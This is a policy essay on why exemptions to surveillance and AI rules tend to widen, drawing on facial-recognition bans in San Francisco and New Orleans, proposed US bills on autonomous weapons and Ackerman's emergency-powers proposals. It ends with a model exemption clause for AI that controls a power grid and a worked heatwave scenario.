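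In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a march is far less serious than the crimes in the Act's annex, so none of the three exceptions would allow a live search for attendees. If police ran the search on recordings afterwards, the ban on live identification would not apply, though other rules might. *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, by epicenter.works, describes how police compared a photo from a protest with more than 600,000 stored faces and investigated an innocent person. The regulator ruled the search unlawful. Police had no lawful basis for it, so the case is not an example of a failed exemption.

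### San Francisco's ban

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large US city to ban its departments, including the police, from using face recognition. The ordinance also required departments to get the Board of Supervisors' approval for other surveillance technology. It didn't cover private businesses or federal agencies at the airport. In a life-threatening emergency, departments could use surveillance technology temporarily and report the use afterwards.

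The first change mainly concerned city employees' iPhones, not policing. The phones could unlock by recognising their owner's face, so a strict reading of the ban covered them. In December 2019 the board allowed departments to keep devices with built-in face recognition if they needed the other features and had no good alternative. The board made this change openly, and it was a sensible correction to a rule that was too broad.

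Voters made a larger change in March 2024 by passing Proposition E, which lets police try a new surveillance technology for up to a year before asking the board to approve a policy for it. Mayor London Breed, who put the measure on the ballot, argued that slow procedures were keeping useful tools from the police. Civil liberties groups objected that police could test unproven technology on the public before anyone else had examined it. The measure did not repeal the face recognition ban.

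Meanwhile some officers had gone around the ban. In May 2024 the Washington Post reported that San Francisco police had asked other agencies to run at least five face searches since 2019, none of which produced a match. The department had disclosed the requests to the board, and its spokesman acknowledged that they violated the ordinance, but the city imposed no penalty. Five requests in over four years is few, but there may have been others that nobody recorded. None of the five depended on an exemption, so narrower exemptions would not have prevented them.

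### New Orleans before and after 2022

New Orleans had a more complicated system to restrict, with surveillance tools spread across city departments, semi-independent agencies and private nonprofits, according to *Neighborhoods Watched*, a 2021 investigation by the local news organisation The Lens. The city had also adopted a $40 million public safety plan that included cameras, licence plate readers and a centre for monitoring them. A rule that binds only the police department would leave out much of such a network.

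In December 2020 the city council banned face recognition and some other surveillance tools. Crime then rose, and police argued that they were losing leads in violent cases. In July 2022 the council voted to let detectives request face searches when investigating listed violent crimes. Under the new rules, trained staff at a state centre run the search, and a match alone can't justify an arrest. The police must also report their requests to the council.

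The exception was seldom used at first, and it achieved little. Politico examined the records from October 2022 to August 2023 and found 15 completed searches, 14 of them for Black suspects. Nine produced no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. Police made one arrest. Fifteen searches are too few to measure the software's accuracy, but they give no sign that detectives had begun to treat the exception as routine.

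Police made much greater use of face recognition through a private nonprofit called Project NOLA. In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that the nonprofit had been running live face recognition on a network of more than 200 cameras. When the software matched someone to its watch list, it sent an alert to officers' phones. The system had contributed to dozens of arrests since early 2023, some for nonviolent offences. Officers did not send those images to the state centre, and the department did not include the arrests in its reports to the council.

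A councillor who read only those reports would have thought the exception was narrow and rarely used. The count of approved searches was probably accurate, but it covered only the slower route, which required paperwork and a trained examiner. Officers had little reason to use that route when a private group could alert them within seconds. This is much closer to evasion than to creep, although the city's dependence on a private network made it easier to claim that the police weren't running the system themselves.

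Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the automatic alerts in April 2025 while the department checked whether they complied with the ordinance. The next month ten men escaped from the city's jail, and Project NOLA's cameras helped police catch one of them within hours. Supporters could reasonably cite this as a case where live identification protected the public. Such a search would also fit the kind of exception the EU allows, if a judge approved it and it was limited to named people suspected of serious crimes. The case is a weaker argument for searching all day for everyone on a private group's list.

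The council then considered an ordinance that would permit live alerts. Passing it would widen the exemption to a rule that had been evaded, and the public could at least hold councillors responsible for the change. But they would be deciding on a system that police already relied on and that had led to arrests, without a complete record of its mistakes. In August 2026, *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*, a highly critical article in Current Affairs, still described face recognition cameras watching people in the French Quarter.

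## Designing exemptions that are hard to stretch

New Orleans set careful conditions for facial recognition searches through a state centre, but its police got their alerts from a private network instead. Drafters therefore have to consider ways around an exemption as well as its wording. Nine design features can help. Each blocks at least one step of the erosion argument but has drawbacks.

### Triggers and approvers

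A word like "critical" lets applicants decide what it means, so drafters can replace it with tests that an applicant might fail. The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a bill that U.S. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, does this for autonomous weapons. It would ban them from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment and supervision. The defense secretary could waive the ban for a particular system only by certifying that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver and that the system is no more likely to depart from the commander's intent than trained people doing the same job under the same conditions. The secretary would have to send Congress test results that demonstrate the system meets the second condition.

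Evidence like this takes many trials to gather. If trained operators err once in a hundred engagements, a weapon would need about 300 trials without an error to establish with 95 percent confidence that it is no worse. If they err once in a thousand, it would need about 3,000. The comparison also requires a measured human error rate. Because an applicant can meet this trigger only by testing, an operator cannot use it to start before the tests are finished.

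Precise wording doesn't help much if the applicant also decides whether the case fits it. Ackerman (2004) makes this point in *The Emergency Constitution* about emergency powers to detain terrorist suspects. He thinks legal standards can supplement a second decision-maker but not replace one, because a president in a crisis can always find good lawyers to stretch a definition. He wants the trigger to be an actual attack instead of a "clear and present danger", because security services always describe threats as serious, in secret reports that outsiders can't check. He rejects a numerical trigger, such as a thousand deaths, in favor of political judgment.

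An outside approver is also less likely to be blamed for a stopped mission after refusing a request. The Roman Republic had a simple version of outside approval. In a crisis, a consul could appoint a dictator but could not choose himself, so he had a reason to resist making the appointment unless the need was real. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators in three centuries, none of whom broke the six-month limit on the office. He doesn't recommend copying the arrangement, which depended on a small aristocracy whose members took turns in office.

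The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, describes a much stricter version for weapons. Her bill would generally ban autonomous weapons, with exceptions for cybersecurity, protecting forces, local defense and non-lethal force. To field any other autonomous weapon, the defense secretary would have to petition Congress, which would have to pass a joint resolution. With emergency arms sales, by contrast, Congress has to pass a law to stop the executive. But under the bill, a deadlocked Congress could block a useful weapon, and the Pentagon would have a strong reason to describe every new weapon as "local defense".

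Outside approvers are not always strict. The treaty members who reviewed methyl bromide requests usually cut them, but the regional bodies that reviewed power-grid exceptions almost never refused one on its merits.

### Expiry dates and harder renewals

Exemptions often last because nobody has planned how to end them. An article from Temple University calls this the "exit problem" in constitutions, which set out who can declare an emergency and how, but cover its ending in much less detail. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed in 2022 that a US presidential emergency lapse within about 20 days unless Congress approves it, and that Congress then vote on each yearly renewal.

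Requiring a vote to renew an exemption may not be enough if renewal becomes a habit. Israel's basic law limits a state of emergency to one year, but parliament can renew it indefinitely by a simple majority. When Ackerman wrote in 2004, the country had been in an official state of emergency since its founding. This shows that an exemption with a one-year limit can still become permanent, though the renewals don't prove that parliament was careless, because Israel faced real threats throughout that time.

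One way to keep exemptions from stretching is to require new facts for each renewal, so that an earlier grant can't be used to justify the next. These facts should cover both the need and the risk. A second heatwave, for example, is new evidence of need but not of whether a control system is safe.

The other remedy is to make each renewal harder than the last. Ackerman's proposal for terrorist emergencies works as follows:

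1. The executive may act alone for a week if the legislature is in session, or two weeks at most if it is not.
2. A simple majority of the legislature can extend the emergency for two or three months.
3. A further two months requires 60 percent, and the two months after that require 70 percent.
4. Every later extension requires 80 percent.

Ackerman expects this to change behavior well before the last vote. A president who will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use the powers with restraint, and legislators who supported the emergency twice can turn against it without looking weak. To show that enough of them might, he cites a scorecard from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). In the Congress in office on September 11, 115 House members voted the ACLU's way on at least 80 percent of the issues it scored, and 88 can block an 80 percent majority if every member votes. But the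 same Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, by overwhelming margins.

He also anticipates the obvious trick of letting the emergency lapse and declaring a new one. After an emergency ends, the majority needed to declare another would fall in the same steps and on the same timetable as it rose.

There is little evidence that requiring larger majorities for later extensions works. Ackerman found only one constitution with a similar rule, South Africa's, which requires 60 percent for extensions after the first few months. But in 1999 the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats, enough to extend an emergency without votes from other parties.

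Exempt systems become less common if each renewal is harder to get than the last. In the stock formula's example, 3 percent of non-exempt systems gain a one-year exemption each year and officials renew 90 percent of exemptions, so the average exemption lasts ten years and 23 percent of systems end up exempt. Suppose instead that officials grant 90 percent of first renewals, 60 percent of second renewals, 30 percent of third renewals, and no fourth renewals. The average exemption then lasts 1 + 0.9 + 0.54 + 0.162, or about 2.6 years, and the exempt share settles at about 7 percent. The first renewal is no harder to get than before, so an operator with a real but temporary problem loses little.

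Time limits on exemptions burden operators whose problem is permanent. Poland lets its president declare an emergency for 90 days, with one 60-day extension, after which it must end regardless of circumstances. Ackerman thinks this invites officials to break the law if a crisis outlasts the limit. Allowing renewals that become very hard to obtain is probably safer than setting a fixed cutoff.

### Caps, safeguards and a way back

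Expiry dates limit how long each exemption lasts, but many short exemptions can still remove most of a rule. A cap on the total forces the approver to compare requests, so an applicant can no longer qualify just by resembling the last one approved. The cap should limit the exempt share of the risk, because a few dangerous systems can matter more than a hundred trivial ones. For a power grid, the measure might be the amount of power that exempt systems control, and for a hospital, the number of patients they affect.

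Methyl bromide exemptions had a cap of this kind, since the treaty's members set a tonnage for each use. However, they based it on the requests, and no AI clause discussed here has a cap at all. The main drawback of a cap is that the strongest case may arrive after weaker ones have filled it. An approver could then end a weaker exemption to make room, but the operator who loses it may already depend on it.

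Substitute safeguards are valuable even if the number of exemptions never falls, because they reduce the harm an exemption can do. Drafters often forget to include compensation as a safeguard. Ackerman wants the government to fully compensate innocent people for time spent in emergency detention, and Canada's Emergencies Act already compensates people injured by emergency measures. Compensation also makes an exemption costly, but the money goes to the people harmed, whereas extra paperwork wastes effort.

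To prevent dependence, the operator needs a funded plan to finish the missing safeguard and must keep its old method working until then. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate's draft defense bill would make the Pentagon assess how AI affects "essential warfighter skills". An assessment would help, but an operator keeps a skill only by paying people to practice it. That may mean running two systems at once, which a small utility or hospital could struggle to afford.

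### Records, publication and automatic review

When a safeguard is missing and no accident happens, people tend to conclude that it was unnecessary. A log that includes near misses can correct that impression. The log should also be hard to alter. In one common method, a program computes a short code from each entry and includes it in the next one. If someone changes an old entry, all the later codes stop matching, and a regulator who kept a copy of yesterday's last code will notice. The method can't detect an event that nobody logged or an entry that was false from the start.

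Someone must also read the log. The Senate's draft would require weapons to record how they select targets and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would give the Pentagon's testing office responsibility for checking that the weapons work as intended, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Ackerman proposes choosing reviewers who want to find mistakes. During an emergency, opposition parties would hold a majority on the oversight committees and see every document. Afterwards, an inquest with an opposition majority would have a year to publish a report. Such reviewers might exaggerate small errors, so he would let the governing party choose each committee's chair from three opposition nominees.

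Publishing exemption decisions lets outsiders notice a change in standards that nobody inside has an incentive to mention. The published record should include refusals, so that readers can calculate a refusal rate, and findings that a system falls outside the rule. Vought requires a civilian agency with no waivers or findings to say so publicly, which helps readers tell whether an agency has none or has failed to publish them. However, public entries can embarrass an operator or help an attacker.

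The final feature is a review of the rule whenever exemptions pass a set number. The Pentagon's weapons directive is now reviewed every year, regardless of how many waivers have been granted. A threshold would force a decision when exemptions start to look like the norm. Officials could keep the count just below the threshold, or use the review as an excuse to loosen a rule that was working. The review should therefore be public, and tightening the exemption should be among its options.

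### How five existing clauses compare

The table scores the wording of five exemptions on these features, with two points for "yes" and one for "partly".

| Feature | Civilian AI waiver (M-25-21) | Supplier exception (NSPM-11) | Weapons waiver (3000.09 with section 1061) | EU AI Act, Article 46 | Methyl bromide critical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger stated as tests, with evidence | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
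| Approver outside the operation | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expiry, with renewal only on new facts | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Approval harder at each renewal | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cap on the total | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Substitute safeguards and an exit plan | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Reliable records and later review | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
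| Grants, refusals and reclassifications published | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Review of the rule at a threshold | No | No | No | No | No |
| Points out of 18 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 10 |

Some of these scores are close calls. The weapons waiver gets a point for records because it leaves in place other duties under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), and testers can still order the military to collect data after a weapon enters service. It gets another for publication because section 1061, the U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires notice to the defense committees, though not to the public. The supplier exception gets no point for publication because reports on it go only to White House advisers.

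The methyl bromide exemption scores highest and is also the only one of the five known to have shrunk almost to nothing. This only weakly supports the features, since substitutes for the chemical probably contributed more to the decline than the exemption procedure did. The total also weights all nine features equally, but an outside approver probably deserves more weight than the rest, because an approver with no stake in the operation can insist on evidence or a shorter term even when the text doesn't require them.

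Slotkin's bill would improve on the current weapons waiver. It would set a substantive test for granting a waiver, limit each waiver to one year, and require the secretary to tell Congress within five days, compared with 30 under section 1061. The secretary would also have to notify Congress again if a modification substantially changed the weapon's algorithms, targets or setting, so a waiver for one weapon could not be stretched to cover a different one without Congress being told. But the secretary would still approve waivers and could renew them by making the same certification.

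### A model clause

The following clause, written for AI that controls a power grid, combines the nine features. Its numbers are illustrative, and another field would need different ones.

1. The regulator may excuse one named system from one named safeguard. The operator must show with records or measurements that serious harm is likely within 14 days, that the system would reduce it, and that no compliant measure could do as well in time.
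2. The regulator decides within 24 hours, and nobody who promotes, sells or runs the system may take part. If waiting would endanger life, the operator may start immediately, but it must apply within six hours and stop if the regulator refuses.
3. The exemption ends after 14 days, or sooner if the harm is no longer likely.
4. A renewal requires new evidence of need and a report on the system's record. The regulator's nine-member board must approve the first renewal by five votes, the second by six and any later one by eight. Another request from the same operator for a similar system within a year counts as a renewal.
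5. Exempt systems may not together control more than 5 percent of the region's peak demand.
6. The operator must limit the damage a failure could do, keep enough staff to run the grid without the system, set aside money to complete the missing safeguard by a fixed date, and compensate anyone the system harms. If the operator misses that date, or otherwise caused the need by planning badly, the regulator may grant or renew the exemption only to protect life or health, and the operator pays a charge to its customers.
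7. The operator sends the regulator a tamper-resistant log every hour. Reviewers who had no part in the decision publish a report within 60 days.
8. Within seven days the regulator publishes every grant, renewal and refusal, and every finding that a system falls outside the rule. It may withhold sensitive details for a year, but not the totals.
9. If more than a tenth of the covered systems receive an exemption or leave the regulated category in one year, the regulator must reopen the rule within 90 days.

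The provision on poor planning makes the operator pay a charge, whereas US purchasing law denies the urgency exemption to an agency that failed to plan. Denying the exemption here would punish residents, who would lose power because of the utility's mistake.

### Two requests in one summer

Suppose a grid operator serves a region where demand peaks at 10,000 megawatts. On Monday 1 July, forecasters predict a severe heatwave from Thursday, and the operator expects to be 300 megawatts short in the evenings. It can import 100 megawatts and pay factories to use 80 megawatts less. To close the remaining gap of 120 megawatts, it would have to cut off about 40,000 homes at a time, even though some residents need air conditioning to stay alive.

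The operator has an AI system that can adjust thousands of batteries and air conditioners much faster than human staff can. In simulations, the system freed 150 to 200 megawatts. It has passed most of its safety tests, but not the one for false sensor readings. The operator asks to put 400 megawatts under the system's control.

The regulator agrees on Tuesday, but only to 200 megawatts, because the operator has no evidence that the system can free more. Another utility's exempt system already controls 250 megawatts, so the 500-megawatt cap would have ruled out the full request anyway. The limit also keeps the system below the 250 megawatts that the operator holds in reserve for sudden failures. Two controllers with the power to disconnect the system must be on duty each evening. The operator also sets aside money to finish the sensor test by 31 July.

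The system runs for seven evenings and nobody loses power. On the fifth evening, a faulty sensor reports that an overheated transformer is cool, and the system sends more power through it. A controller disconnects the system after four minutes. The exemption ends when the weather breaks on 11 July, five days before the latest date it could have ended.

On 12 August the operator applies again. Forecasters predict the same heat and the same gap of 120 megawatts, and the operator cites its seven successful evenings. The reviewers note in their report that a system that caused a blackout on one evening in ten would still have a 48 percent chance of getting through seven without one. The near miss also involved the kind of fault that the operator had not tested for.

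The new forecast counts as new evidence of need. But the operator missed its deadline for the sensor test because it had assigned the engineers to other work, so the board may now approve only what protects life or health. The operator wants 120 megawatts to keep homes connected and another 80 to avoid buying expensive power. The board votes five to four to allow the 120 megawatts for seven days and refuses the other 80. It requires a controller to confirm any instruction based on a sensor whose readings differ from those of neighboring sensors, and the operator pays the charge. Another request within the year would need six votes, so the operator would have to win over a member who voted against this one.

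By then three of the region's 20 covered systems, or 15 percent, have had exemptions, and the regulator must reopen the rule. Suppose it finds that the full set of tests takes nine months but the sensor test takes only six weeks. It could require the sensor test first and let any system that passes it control a small amount of power while the other tests continue. Operators would have less need for exemptions, and the public could comment on the change.

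Under a clause like the civilian AI waiver, the operator's own AI officer could have waived the test in July on the grounds that it impeded critical operations. The system could then have stayed on after the heatwave without a second request in August. The officer would have had to certify the waiver again the following summer, when staff might no longer remember how to run the grid without the system.

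### Delay, secrecy, evasion and repeal

The model clause will sometimes lead to deaths. An operator may spend a day gathering evidence while people are in danger, or a cautious board may refuse a system that would have worked. Letting operators start before they have permission reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because some will be afraid to. Gillibrand's bill lets the Pentagon notify Congress up to 48 hours after deploying a high-consequence system in extraordinary circumstances, instead of 15 days before. It relaxes only the notice requirement, so the system would still need its tests and a senior official's written approval. Such a narrow exception makes sense if the notice is the main cause of delay, but it wouldn't have helped the grid operator.

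No clause can keep an exemption temporary if the emergency is permanent. Ackerman concedes that his ladder suits occasional attacks, not a campaign of violence that lasts for years. Similarly, if the region has a dangerous heatwave every month, it needs more generating capacity or a different rule.

The need for secrecy justifies withholding some details, but rarely yearly totals. Ackerman points out that much sensitive information soon loses its value because investigators move on to other places. Under his stricter renewal rules, an executive needs opposition votes and so has more reason to hide its mistakes, which is why he gives opposition legislators access to all the documents. For classified AI, a small committee with that access is probably the best available substitute for public scrutiny, though its members can't explain their objections freely.

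A strict waiver may also lead users to declare that a system is not high-impact instead of seeking a waiver. This seems to have happened in US civilian agencies, which reported 110 such findings and almost no waivers. Under the model clause, these findings are published and count toward the threshold. A regulator could also check a random sample. If 10 of the 110 findings were wrong, checking 22 would have about a 90 percent chance of catching at least one error. Checking every finding would be safer but would burden many harmless systems.

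Sampling works only if the category has a reasonably clear boundary, which autonomous weapons lack. The Pentagon has a working group that can advise whether a weapon needs senior review, but it does so only on request, and all its members work for the government. None of this stops an operator that ignores the rule without asking anyone. The regulator needs inspections and penalties to deal with such operators. Without them, a demanding exemption may reward the least honest users.

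Ackerman considers a more basic objection, that elaborate emergency procedures encourage officials to use them: "If you build it, they will come". He thinks the risk is worth taking because, without such procedures, courts improvise in a crisis and their decisions become precedents. The objection is weaker for AI rules because most of them already have an exemption.

An executive can still rewrite the clause, as President Trump did when he replaced the 2024 framework for national security AI. Putting the clause in a statute helps, but drafters must decide how the statute refers to rules that the executive controls. Section 1061 applies to whichever version of the weapons directive is current, so a new version that exempted more weapons would leave fewer waivers to report. Slotkin's bill instead ties most uses of AI in autonomous weapons to the directive "dated January 25, 2023". The Pentagon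 could not weaken that standard by issuing a new version, but the law would also preserve any definitions that had become outdated.

Neither bill has become law. In June the Senate committee adopted a different Democratic proposal, which would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law. The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion.

A legislature can also make it harder to loosen exemption rules for operators that already hold exemptions. Poland's constitution forbids changes to the laws on extraordinary measures while such measures are in force. An AI statute could similarly say that changes to an exemption clause do not apply to exemptions already granted. A government with enough votes could repeal that provision too, but it would have to do so openly, and an operator could not count on getting looser terms before its exemption expired.
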